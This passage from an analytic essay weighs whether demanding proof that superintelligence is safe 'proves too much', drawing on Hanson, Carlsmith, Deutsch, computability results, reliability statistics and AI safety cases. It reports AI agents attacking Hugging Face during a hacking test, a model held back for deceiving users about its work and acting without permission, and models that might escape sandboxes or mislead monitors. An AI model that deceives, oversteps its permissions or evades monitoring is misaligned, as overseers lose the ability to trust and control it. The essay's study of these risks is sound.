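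Nobody could have shown in advance that any of these governments would be safe. The Americans who drafted a constitution in 1787 could not prove that it would prevent tyranny or civil war. It protected slavery, over which the country fought a civil war 74 years later. The German constitution of 1919 was among the most democratic of its time, but it gave the president emergency powers, which Hitler's government used to suspend civil liberties within weeks of taking office. A founder can study earlier constitutions, divide power between institutions and make amendment possible. These precautions are sensible, but they don't prove that a government will be safe.

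Most constitutions and companies, like electricity, fall outside premise 3 because they could not end humanity's prospects, but a constitution for a country with nuclear weapons is different. Russians voted on theirs in December 1993, two months after President Yeltsin sent tanks to shell the parliament. It put the president in command of armed forces with thousands of nuclear warheads. A bad arrangement could have contributed to a nuclear war, and no one could show that it wouldn't. Yet adopting a constitution was surely permissible, because Russia needed one and leaving command unsettled would have been dangerous too.

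This is a much better counterexample than electricity, and it shows that premise 3 needs amending. Defenders of the premise can limit it to cases where people can avoid the danger by not building the thing. The amended premise allows the Russian constitution but still forbids superintelligence, unless the *Persuasion* essay is right that a ban would be dangerous too.

### Hanson on changed descendants

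Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the argument for fearing AI applies equally to future generations. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his summary, they argue that evolution or training may shape how a mind behaves but reveals little about what that mind will want in new conditions. Humans, for example, evolved to seek energy-rich food and then invented sucralose, which is sweet but gives them no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody can predict what today's AI systems will want once they are far more powerful, and that most of the things they might want would lead them to kill everyone.

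Hanson replies that such arguments "prove way too much", because they apply to any descendants changed by training or natural selection. If the people of the future are divided into a small group, "us", and a much larger group, "them", nobody can predict what the larger group will want, and it will be far stronger. By the same reasoning, it will kill the smaller group, so people today should prevent any large, changed population from ever existing, which hardly anyone believes about their great-grandchildren.

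His summary leaves out the book's premise that AI will be alien. One of the passages he quotes predicts a mind "almost absolutely different from anything that humans evolved". This is false of great-grandchildren, who will have human brains and bodies. Someone may doubt that it is true of AI, since developers train AI systems on a vast amount of human writing. But then the dispute is about whether AI minds will be alien, and the parallel with descendants does not settle that.

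Hanson considers two possible differences between AI and other descendants. One, which some people suggested to him, is that AI might change faster. He answers that human culture should also change fairly quickly, and that he does not see why clock time matters rather than how much happens to the creatures concerned. But clock time matters a great deal to the people who are alive now. Ordinarily, most members of a generation die of old age before their successors' values replace theirs, so the successors need not push anyone aside. If the same amount of change took five years, nearly everyone with the old values would still be alive.

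Others told him that human desires are less pliable than an AI system's, and he answers that culture makes humans very pliable too. Culture does shape many values, but it does not follow that everything varies. The philosopher A. C. Grayling points out in *An AI as a person* that evolution has already adapted human beings at birth to sociality, which he regards as the root of morality. Parents and teachers work on a child who is already disposed to care about other people. That disposition often fails, but an AI developer cannot assume that an AI has it at all.

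He also suspects that training reveals something about what a mind will later want. In the comments on a repost of Hanson's review, Falk Lieder argued that the taste for sucralose was predictable. An animal with limited time and brainpower has to recognise food by a few signs, so a substance with the right sign and no nutrition will fool it. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, comedy or monasticism from natural selection. Both seem right, which suggests that developers may be able to foresee some kinds of error without being able to list them all. An incomplete list cannot show that every unforeseen error will be harmless, as monasticism is.

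In the review Hanson attacks a prediction of doom, but two years earlier, in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he attacked the demand for proof itself. He complains there that people who fear AI rely on the mere logical possibility that an AI will suddenly become much more capable and suddenly turn murderous. Because nobody can prove this will not happen, he says, they want developers to stop until they can build AI that is totally under control. His main answer is that AI systems are "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean anything that shapes how later generations behave, including culture. In his view, AI systems will carry our genes because developers are giving them human traits such as humour, friendship and respect for law. He thinks hostility towards one's own descendants is an evolutionary mistake.

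He compares this hostility to a ban on leaving Earth, which somebody might defend by arguing that settlers in space will one day outnumber the people on Earth and may even kill them. He thinks such a ban is plainly wrong, because the settlers do not exist yet and would be everyone's descendants. But the ban would be sensible if there were good evidence that the settlers, descendants or not, would kill everyone on Earth, and foolish if the danger were remote. Whether the hostility is justified likewise depends on how dangerous AI is. If natural selection has made people favour their descendants, that explains a feeling but does not show that they ought to act on it whatever the descendants would do.

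### What Carlsmith accepts and rejects

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes Hanson more seriously than most defenders of the safety demand do. To "other" a group is to treat its members as alien and threatening because they are different. As Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's charge, people fear future AI systems more than future humans because they think AI is more likely to commit murder and to create a worthless future. Both beliefs are false, according to the charge, so the greater fear is only prejudice in favour of one's own kind.

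Carlsmith thinks the point about worthless futures has some force. Human values have changed enormously, often for reasons other than good reasoning. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson says that people have changed their values about work, family, death and international relations, usually at the end of a fight, after which the winners told stories about why everyone should be pleased. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by the present, but he agrees that people who worry about what AI will value should also ask what their human successors will value.

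Carlsmith draws a different conclusion, though. If human values really will drift until the future is worthless by present standards, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to steer human values more, and no reason to relax about AI. He gives little weight to the fact that people today are glad the Greeks did not fix everyone's values in advance, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they ended up with, and creatures who loved causing suffering would be too. He asks whether the Greeks themselves would have been glad, after thinking it through. If a good argument could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then by his own standards a Greek ban on abolition would have been a mistake. Hanson cannot easily say this, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with the changes in values.

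Carlsmith thinks Hanson under-argues the claim that AI systems would not murder humans. Hanson expects developers to design AI systems to fit into human jobs, and laws and social pressure to restrain them as they restrain people. But a system trained to do a human job need not have human values, and laws work only if someone can enforce them. A frail pensioner is fairly safe from a strong young burglar because the police are stronger than both. If AI systems came to hold most of the physical power, humans might be unable to enforce the law against them.

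A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defends Hanson here, arguing that clever people could probably overpower everybody else but never try, because they do not think of themselves as a side. AI systems might be just as divided, and a system that tried to recruit others for a coup would risk exposure each time it asked. This is a good objection to stories in which all AI systems act as one, but it does not show that humans would be safe among them, because rival powers can agree at the expense of someone weaker. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, European governments that distrusted one another agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African ruler took part.

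### Deutsch on AI systems as people

The physicist David Deutsch thinks it is a mistake even to look for proof. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, takes artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a program that can create new explanations. He regards anything that can do this as a person, whether made of cells or silicon. He does not think current systems are early versions of AGI, and a summary of a talk by Deutsch and Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, includes the point that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. Developers of ordinary AI set a goal and narrow the program's search towards it. An AGI would choose its own goals, so creating one would be more like raising a child than like programming.

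He accepts premise 2 in its permanent sense. He writes that for an AGI there is "no way of proving, from its initial state, what it won't eventually think" except by running it, though the same is true of every baby. A developer who could rule out certain thoughts beforehand would have built something less than a person.

Any newborn might grow up to order a nuclear war or release an engineered virus, and no parent can show otherwise. The rule would forbid having children if "could cause" in premise 3 covered every possibility, however remote. Defenders of the premise therefore have to say how likely a catastrophe must be before the demand for evidence applies, and then argue that superintelligence passes that threshold and a baby does not. Most of them would be happy to do so, but the argument then depends on an estimate of how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe.

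Deutsch says AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", and that an enslaved AGI would be entitled to rebel. His safeguard is to give them full human rights and raise them as members of an open society, where people are not inherently inclined to violence. Courts could punish AGIs that commit crimes. Fines would hurt them because each copy of an AGI would need its own hardware, which costs money.

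Deutsch calls it a fallacy that AGIs would be uniquely dangerous because they could run on better and better hardware, since the same technology will speed up human thought. He also denies that they could have ideas beyond human reach. He argues that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can imitate any other, so humans can think whatever an AGI can, given enough time and memory. This may well be right in principle, but it gives no protection in practice. A person could in principle work through a modern chess program with a pencil, but would die long before choosing a move. People would need to get the extra speed and memory before a dangerous AGI appeared, and Deutsch gives no reason to expect that they will.

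If he is right that an AGI would be a person, the safety demand becomes harder to meet. He expects that testing an AGI while creating it may be counterproductive and even immoral, as testing can be in the education of children. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* also argues that people who create AI systems with moral status would probably have duties to them like those of a parent. A developer with such duties could not rightly lock a system up for years and deceive it to see how it behaved. But nobody has a duty to create the system. A couple who believed that only lifelong imprisonment would stop their future child from hurting others would have an excellent reason not to have the child.

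### Would sudden human enhancement need caution too?

The comparison with children works best when the newcomers will be about as powerful as everyone else. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) asks what happens when they are not, and whether the standard reasons for distrusting an all-powerful AI would also condemn an all-powerful human. Two sets of values can favor the same actions in everyday life but very different ones when someone pursues them without limit. A classical utilitarian, who wants to maximize happiness and minimize suffering, and a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, will support the same hospital. Given control of the universe, the first might fill it with blissful minds, while the second might prefer it empty.

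If small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, then nearly every human is untrustworthy by nearly every other human's standards. Taken to the limit, this reasoning implies that each person can trust only their present self. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and he says Yudkowsky does not either. Carlsmith suggests that much of the fear comes from imagining any single agent with unlimited power. People have never shared exactly the same values, and have lived together with "a heavy dose of not having to find out" what others would do as dictators.

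A defender of the safety demand can therefore accept part of the objection and say that making some humans suddenly and enormously more intelligent would also require caution. If an implant put one company's staff as far beyond other people as superintelligence is supposed to be, nobody could show beforehand that they would use the advantage well, and it is hard to see why everyone else should take the chance. The staff would begin with ordinary human motives, but that would not guarantee good conduct, since Stalin began with them too.

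This concession is much easier to accept than giving up electricity would be. Many countries already prohibit creating children with edited genes, and in 2019 a Chinese court imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui for creating the first ones. These restrictions mainly protect the children's health and have little to do with fear that the children might take over. Still, they show that many people can accept limits on enhancement without finding them absurd.

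Ordinary descendants do not require the same concession. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. Psychologists disagree about how much of this reflects a real gain in intelligence, but even if all of it did, each generation was only slightly ahead of its parents and grew up in their care. Nobody has strong grounds to fear an irrecoverable catastrophe from such gradual improvement, so a critic who says that the safety demand would forbid smarter descendants must have a sudden and large improvement in mind, and in that case it is no longer obvious that people should go ahead.

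### Which differences matter

Each of these parallels has something in common with superintelligence, but each also has protections that superintelligence might lack.

| Parallel case | Shared with superintelligence | Inherited human motives | Slow change | Rough equality of power | Mutual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Goals of their own; abilities beyond any individual's | Yes, through their staff | Usually | Yes, with rivals; governments are stronger | Yes, on workers and customers |
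| Governments | The same, plus command of weapons | Yes, through officials and soldiers | Usually, though a coup takes days | Between some states; rarely with their own citizens | Yes, on soldiers and taxpayers |
| Ordinary descendants | Values that nobody can predict; eventual control of the world | Yes | Yes, over decades | Yes | Yes, between young and old |
| Suddenly enhanced humans | Abilities far beyond other people's | Yes, at least at first | No | No | Partly |

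Inherited motives are probably the weakest of the four protections, since humans with ordinary motives have carried out genocides. They are also the one protection that developers have some chance of passing on to AI systems, by training those systems on human writing and rewarding decent behaviour.

Equality of power seems to matter more. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that if adding powerful beings with different values always made people worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. Yet few people would expect to live better in a world of 800 million than in a world of 8 billion, although each of them would have a larger share of the power. The commenter thinks the same could hold for a world with many AI systems, if they are not warlike and do not unite against humans. That is plausible for systems about as capable as people. New humans arrive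 helpless, grow up to be about as strong as everyone else, and do work that others will pay for, but none of this has to be true of a superintelligence.

Being needed protects people even from those who are much stronger, though not always well. Slave owners needed their slaves, so they had a reason to keep them alive but no reason to free them. Colonists who wanted land and had little use for the labour of the people living on it often drove those people out or killed them. A superintelligence would at first need humans to run the power stations and make the chips. It would stop needing humans once machines could do that work, and its developers would probably be trying to build such machines.

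## Whether the demand is for proof or for a bounded risk

Critics who cite electricity and nuclear power usually assume that defenders of the safety demand want proof. Many defenders reply that they want only good evidence that the risk is small.

This reply does not cover everyone, since Hunt and Yampolskiy ask for proof and reject merely probabilistic confidence. Others might accept a long record of testing without a failure, or a reasoned estimate that the risk is below some limit. These standards would have forbidden very different things.

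### Mathematical proof

One argument that nobody could ever prove a superintelligence safe comes from computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot do. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. This is the halting problem. If such a predictor existed, somebody could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite, running for ever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping otherwise. The predictor would be wrong about that program, so no predictor can always be right.

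*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) extends this result to harm. Suppose a program could tell whether running any given program on any given input would hurt people. For any program T, we can write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program hurts people if and only if T stops, so a perfect harm detector would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world, and conclude that nobody can guarantee its containment.

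They also use Rice's theorem, published in 1953. It covers yes-or-no questions about what a program does, including whether it causes harm and whether it ever prints the letter X. No procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that whether a machine displays superintelligence is a question of this type, so people might not know when a superintelligent machine had arrived. A more recent paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, similarly argues from Turing and Gödel that any sufficiently powerful AI model will behave unpredictably.

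But whether a program plays legal chess is also a question of this type, and programmers have been writing chess programs for decades. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone will not set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, and that people use their phones anyway because they are confident, for all practical purposes, that it will not. They add that the same confidence may not be justified for a superintelligence. That may be true, but the theorem cannot be the reason, because it applies equally to the phone. Anyone who defends premise 2 with undecidability alone is open to the simplest form of the proves-too-much objection.

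The theorem rules out only a detector that always gives an answer and is never wrong. Engineers can still build one that sometimes gives up and blocks whatever it cannot clear. Compilers for many programming languages work this way, rejecting some sound programs so that every program they accept is free of certain errors. Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence containable only if a control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act in all other cases. Safety requires only the first condition. A strategy that also blocked many harmless actions would still be safe, though it would make the machine less useful, perhaps nearly useless.

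People can also prove things about a particular program even when no method works for all programs. One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples, the busy beaver, has since shown this. A busy beaver is a program that writes more marks on a blank tape before stopping than any other program of its size, and no general procedure can identify one. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the record for programs with five internal states belonged to one that ran for 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had settled whether about 40 of its rivals ever stopped. In 2024 an online group settled all of them and proved that the record holder was the busy beaver for its size. Such proofs can be extremely hard. This one came 35 years after the record holder was discovered, even though the instructions for programs of this size fit in a table with ten entries.

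Busy beavers are unusually hard to analyse because people select them for extreme behaviour. An engineer can instead write a program to be easy to check. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argued that formal verification, checking a design by mathematical proof, is practical only when engineers have designed the system with it in mind. In 2009, Australian researchers finished a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 9,000 lines, meets its specification. Nobody has come close to this for a large AI model. Developers train such models instead of writing them line by line, and no one has a specification of safe behaviour to check them against. Alfonseca and colleagues think the method could never extend to superintelligence, because a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change must take in the whole state of the world.

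Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, are more hopeful. They want developers to start with a few components proved to be aligned, meaning that the components do what people intend, and to combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. Developers could build infinitely many provably aligned systems this way. Melo and colleagues present the idea as support for Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who favor proof, as Yampolskiy does, and have argued that provably safe systems are the only viable path to controllable AGI.

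The systems must also be certain to stop. An ordinary neural network meets this condition because it does a fixed amount of calculation for each output. In principle, someone could then check the network by trying every possible input, but a message of only 100 characters, at eight bits each, can take 2⁸⁰⁰ forms, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues instead suggest a filter, a second program that checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default.

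The guarantee does not hold for AI agents, because they feed their own outputs back in and may run indefinitely. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same work, proposes a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. There would be perhaps 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one.

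The title of the published paper overstates the result. Melo and colleagues admit that guaranteeing a system will halt does not make it aligned and only makes its alignment possible to check. Their filter needs a program that can recognise a bad output, and they assume one is available. If the output is a new drug or a thousand lines of code, judging it requires predicting its effects in the world, which is most of the original problem.

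Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that accepting less than perfect safety would not help, because verifying safety is "coNP-complete, even for non-zero error tolerances". No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly. But the preprint assumes that a system is safe only if somebody has proved that no input leads to catastrophe. Its definition of robust safety also requires the system to stay safe under small changes to every input, which is stricter than perfect safety on the original inputs. People who accept a bounded risk, by contrast, would tolerate an occasional failure. Moreover, a problem that is hard in the worst case can be manageable in practice. Chip designers routinely check that two circuits behave identically, which is also a coNP-complete problem.

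### Why MIRI does not ask for proof

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, is very pessimistic about superintelligence but does not insist on proof that it is safe. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for the two men's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No." MIRI thinks such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, and would probably not be worth pursuing if it were possible. It approves of society taking justified risks.

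Part of its reasoning is that a proof covers a mathematical description of a machine, and the real machine may not match the description. Somebody might prove from a circuit diagram that no program can alter a particular memory cell, but a program can do so in a rowhammer attack by rapidly and repeatedly changing the cells on either side until electromagnetic interference alters the one between them. The proof for the seL4 kernel has the same weakness, since it assumes that the hardware works as described. This is a good reason not to rely on proof alone, but a proof is still useful because it removes a whole class of faults and leaves engineers with a shorter list of assumptions to check.

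MIRI opposes superintelligence because it expects disaster by default. It thinks developers would grow a mind whose drives were only loosely related to what they intended, and that nobody is close to knowing how to make such a mind friendly. It compares humanity to people asking a driver to pull over because the car is heading for a cliff, not because a seat belt is faulty.

The proves-too-much objection does not apply to this position, because a rule against building things that will predictably kill everyone permits electricity, reactors, companies and children. But MIRI has to defend a much stronger premise, that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe and not merely that it could. Grace and Hanson dispute this forecast. Unlike the people in the car, who can see the cliff, MIRI relies on a chain of arguments about systems that nobody has built.

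### A long enough test record

A developer who cannot prove that a system is safe could run it for a long time and point out that nothing has gone wrong. Statisticians have a simple rule for how much this shows. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the failure rate were higher, a run of *n* trials without a failure would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. So after such a run, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. This rule gives the earlier figure of 30,000 reactor-years for a limit of one meltdown in 10,000 years.

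The rule works well for moderate risks. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, doctors can be fairly confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. Ruling out rarer harms takes much larger trials. The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield was later estimated to cause one extra bowel obstruction for every 32,000 infants. To rule out that risk, the manufacturer would have needed a trial of about 96,000 infants without a single case, and in practice more, because some infants get the obstruction without the vaccine. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines ran trials with more than 60,000 infants each.

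For the most dangerous failures, the required testing time becomes impractical. Aircraft engineers commonly want a critical system to fail less than once in a billion hours. To show this by testing alone, they would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for a failure would still be 114 years, and testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

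Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to measure how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its bugs, and project the trend. Using data from six programs, they calculated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the answer that most versions give. If three versions each failed independently once in a million runs, two would almost never fail together. But in an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, probably because the teams found the same parts of the problem difficult.

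Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept lower reliability or give up measuring it by experiment, and they liked neither option. Aviation regulators have in effect given up on measuring it. They instead require developers to follow a strict process of tracing the code to written requirements and testing every decision in the most critical parts. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, on methods that predict a program's reliability from how its development went. The standard gives no guidance on these methods because they did not produce "results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims.

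A demand for statistical demonstration would therefore have grounded every airliner that depends on software, including the Airbus A320, which began carrying passengers under computerised flight control in 1988. Regulators still had good reasons to approve it, because the pilots had a limited mechanical backup, a crash would kill a few hundred people at most, and airlines could ground the fleet if a fault appeared.

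AI developers can accumulate test hours more easily than aircraft engineers, because they can make copies much more cheaply. A million copies of a model would accumulate three billion hours in about four months. But developers would have to build the superintelligence before testing it, so test results cannot meet a condition for building it. The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. An AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer system, never gets a real opportunity to take over a power grid, however long it runs. A system that can tell it is being tested may also behave differently.

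### Planes, drugs and reactors

In the debate that Shapira hosted, Ball said that regulators do not ask anyone to prove a negative. The Federal Aviation Administration asks a manufacturer for positive statements, mostly about parts, rather than proof that its plane will never crash. For example, the statements might be that the metal in a turbine blade has a composition that meets a certain standard, and that the company that made the blade has an officer responsible for managing risk. Ball then asked what a company could affirm about a system that is by nature extremely general. A plane has one function and everyone can recognise a crash, whereas the same AI model might draft a contract and design a protein.

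Tegmark agreed about planes. He said the government can ask for an overall result, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure, and let the company work out how to achieve it. It does the same with medicines. If a company cannot show that the lead in a promising antibiotic is safe, it can find out whether the drug works without it. He wants independent experts with no money at stake to weigh an AI company's evidence in the same way.

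These examples show that a regulator can judge a product without prescribing what goes into it, but they do not fully answer Ball. Butler and Finelli said nobody could measure average flight hours before a failure for critical software, which is why regulators rely heavily on the standards for parts and processes that Ball described. Drug companies can count side effects because they test on people like their future patients and because most side effects are survivable. Nobody has an accepted method for calculating the chance that an AI system will overthrow a government.

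Tegmark also told Ball, wrongly, that thalidomide caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The usual estimate is about 10,000 affected babies worldwide, very few of them American. The drug never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept refusing to approve it without better evidence of its safety. The real history supports Tegmark's argument better than his version does, because Kelsey spared her country a disaster by insisting on evidence beforehand.

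His claim that the law limits the risk of a meltdown to one in 10,000 years also seems too strong, because that figure appears to be a policy goal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses one in 10,000 per reactor per year as a benchmark for serious damage to the core, but it has licensed reactors mainly on whether their designs can withstand specified accidents.

If 400 reactors each just met the benchmark, one would melt down about every 25 years, or once in 10,000 reactor-years. The actual rate has been higher, about one in every 4,000. At least five power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Nobody held the Soviet reactor to the American benchmark, but the record still suggests that calculations can underestimate the risk even for machines that engineers understand well.

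A standard of bounded risk would have allowed electric light and the A320, and probably the first power stations. It might also have allowed Fermi's reactor of 1942. His team had first taken measurements on smaller piles of uranium and graphite. On the day of the experiment, they withdrew the last control rod a little at a time, comparing the neutron count with his predictions. The parallel cases are therefore a weak objection to a demand only for bounded risk.

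### How large is the risk?

Such a defender still has to show that superintelligence exceeds the bound, and estimates of the risk differ by a factor of thousands. Ball's is about 0.01 per cent and Tegmark's is over 90 per cent. (Shapira, comparing them on air, misquoted Ball's as 0.1 per cent.) They estimated different events, since Ball's takeover involves mass killing, whereas people could lose control in Tegmark's sense without dying. But this difference probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

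Neither Ball nor Tegmark had anything like a reactor engineer's calculation. Ball suspects that if a model seemed likely to overthrow the government, the company would withhold it and call the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide would not have sold it either if they had known what it would do. He cited a paper he wrote with three graduate students at MIT on recursive scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems help people supervise stronger ones. He called this the most popular approach to controlling superintelligence, and said they found that it fails 92 per cent of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. That estimate is only as reliable as the model behind it. It gives some reason to think that this method is not good enough, but it does not show that every other method would fail too.

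Even Ball's figure might be too high for a regulator. A chance of 0.01 per cent is one in 10,000, the same as the yearly benchmark for damage to a reactor core. The core damage at Three Mile Island killed few people, if any. Anyone who accepts one in 10,000 for an accident like that should want a far smaller chance of one that could kill a large share of humanity. Ball could reply that a regulator should also count the benefits, which he expects to be enormous, or that he gave the figure off the cuff.

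His main objection, however, is to a regulator that would also try to protect jobs, not to the bound. He said he would not worry about the outcome if the Supreme Court had to vote in public on whether each new frontier model was likely to take over the world, although he would oppose such a law for other reasons. He expects the justices would unanimously clear even a very capable future model.

When estimates differ this much, the choice of who bears the burden of proof could decide the matter before anyone has agreed on a number. If a company must convince independent experts that the risk is below, say, one in a million, it will fail as long as many of them think like Tegmark. If a regulator must show that the risk is above the limit before it can stop anything, it will probably fail too.

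### Safety cases

In some industries the company bears the burden of proof and meets it with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can include proofs, test results and calculations without depending on any one of them. Specifying the context is difficult for AI, because a company sells a general system for use in almost any context.

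OpenAI has begun to write safety cases all the same. In late September 2026 it described how a developer could make one for training a new model, a stage before most approval systems apply. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was not sure that the plan would be enough but thought it would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out. OpenAI also wrote that month that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement by AI systems "unless and until it can be done safely", according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. OpenAI, which could be among the first to take that step, is demanding safety in advance, but it does not mention proof.

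Before training starts there is no model to test, so the evidence has to come from earlier models, the training method and the arrangements for containing the new model. OpenAI relies heavily on containment. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during research. It thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its sandboxes. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

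OpenAI says it stopped relying on sandboxes alone after July 2026, when its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. It now uses several layers of protection, so that if one fails another may catch the problem. This is sensible, but the experiment with the 27 programs suggests the extra layers may add less protection than they seem to. Two layers that each fail once in 1,000 times will fail together once in a million times only if their failures are independent. They may not be, because a model clever enough to escape a sandbox may also be clever enough to mislead the system that monitors it.

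OpenAI has also brought in outsiders, as Tegmark would want. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations that will assess its models, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the details. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert human control.
- Strong tests do not provoke them into subversion.
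- They have not attempted it while OpenAI's employees were using them.
- If they reasoned about subversion, somebody could detect the reasoning.

This answers Ball's question about what anyone could affirm of a general system fairly well, because none of the claims requires listing everything the system might do. The second and third claims rest on an absence of failures, so the 3/*n* rule limits what they can establish. According to Mowshowitz, the agreements also give the assessors less access than an employee has, although Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised them equal access.

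OpenAI has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI ran these tests on a finished model, which it could still decline to release. If a superintelligence could do damage before release, tests like these would come too late, and the safety case would have to rest on what the developers knew before they trained it.

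## Whether irreversible failure sets superintelligence apart

A test result is useful only if people can still act on it. Defenders of the safety demand say that nobody could act after a superintelligence had failed, and that this separates it from electricity, reactors and almost everything else it is compared to.

### Tegmark's threshold

In the debate that Shapira hosted, Tegmark sorted technologies by how much damage one mistake can do. People could learn from their mistakes with fire and cars, but he puts hydrogen bombs above the threshold where even one mistake is too many. He argued that nobody wants to let supermarkets sell them and wait for a nuclear winter before deciding that this was unwise. He added that society does not let him start plutonium research in his MIT laboratory, however careful he promises to be.

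He thinks superintelligence is far more dangerous than the hydrogen bomb. In the worst case he cites, a nuclear war with Russia would kill about 99 per cent of Americans, many of them by starvation, and leave some 3 million alive, who could in principle rebuild. But he thinks that if people lost control of a superintelligence, they would never regain control.

A technology is above the threshold if one failure could leave nobody able to recover. Irreversibility alone is not enough. Every death is irreversible, and so in practice was electrification, since no modern city could return to gaslight. But after a lineman died, other people could still make the wiring safer.

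The hydrogen bomb is an awkward example for someone who wants a ban, because governments built it. The laws Tegmark mentions keep it out of private hands but leave it with a few states. If similar laws governed superintelligence, a few states would control it, which is close to the monopoly that Ball fears.

Tegmark's other example, research that makes viruses more dangerous, supports his argument better. He says the US government has restricted it, and laboratories need special facilities and prior approval even for some less alarming work. He sees AI companies' plans to automate AI research as the digital equivalent. Ball would rather control physical bottlenecks, for instance by requiring companies that sell custom DNA to check whether a customer is trying to build a pathogen. Such checks would help against a person who used AI to design a virus, but much less against an AI system that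 was itself trying to take control, because it might not need a virus.

### Betting everything

The blogger Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion from a rule for gamblers. A gambler starts with $1,000 and can bet any amount once a day on a coin flip, double or nothing. The gambler guesses right 75 per cent of the time, so each dollar bet returns $1.50 on average, and betting everything every day gives the highest average result. But after five days of this the gambler has a 76 per cent chance of being broke, and after 50 days the chance of having any money left is below one in a million. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a better rule. For a bet like this one, the gambler should stake a share of their money equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is half. The money then grows by about 14 per cent a day in the long run, and the gambler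 is never wiped out.

Alexander was replying to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had blamed anti-nuclear activists for the world's reliance on fossil fuels. Alexander agrees with him about nuclear power. More reactors might have meant one or two more Chernobyls, but they would have saved tens of thousands of people a year from air pollution. Humanity would have been risking a small part of what it has, at good odds. With a technology that could destroy the world, it would be risking everything, and Alexander thinks people should treat that differently even if the odds are good. He does not rule out such a bet, since he finds a world that never tries to build AI depressing too. Aaronson's view is similar. In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he doubts parts of their story but wants governments to be more cautious about AI.

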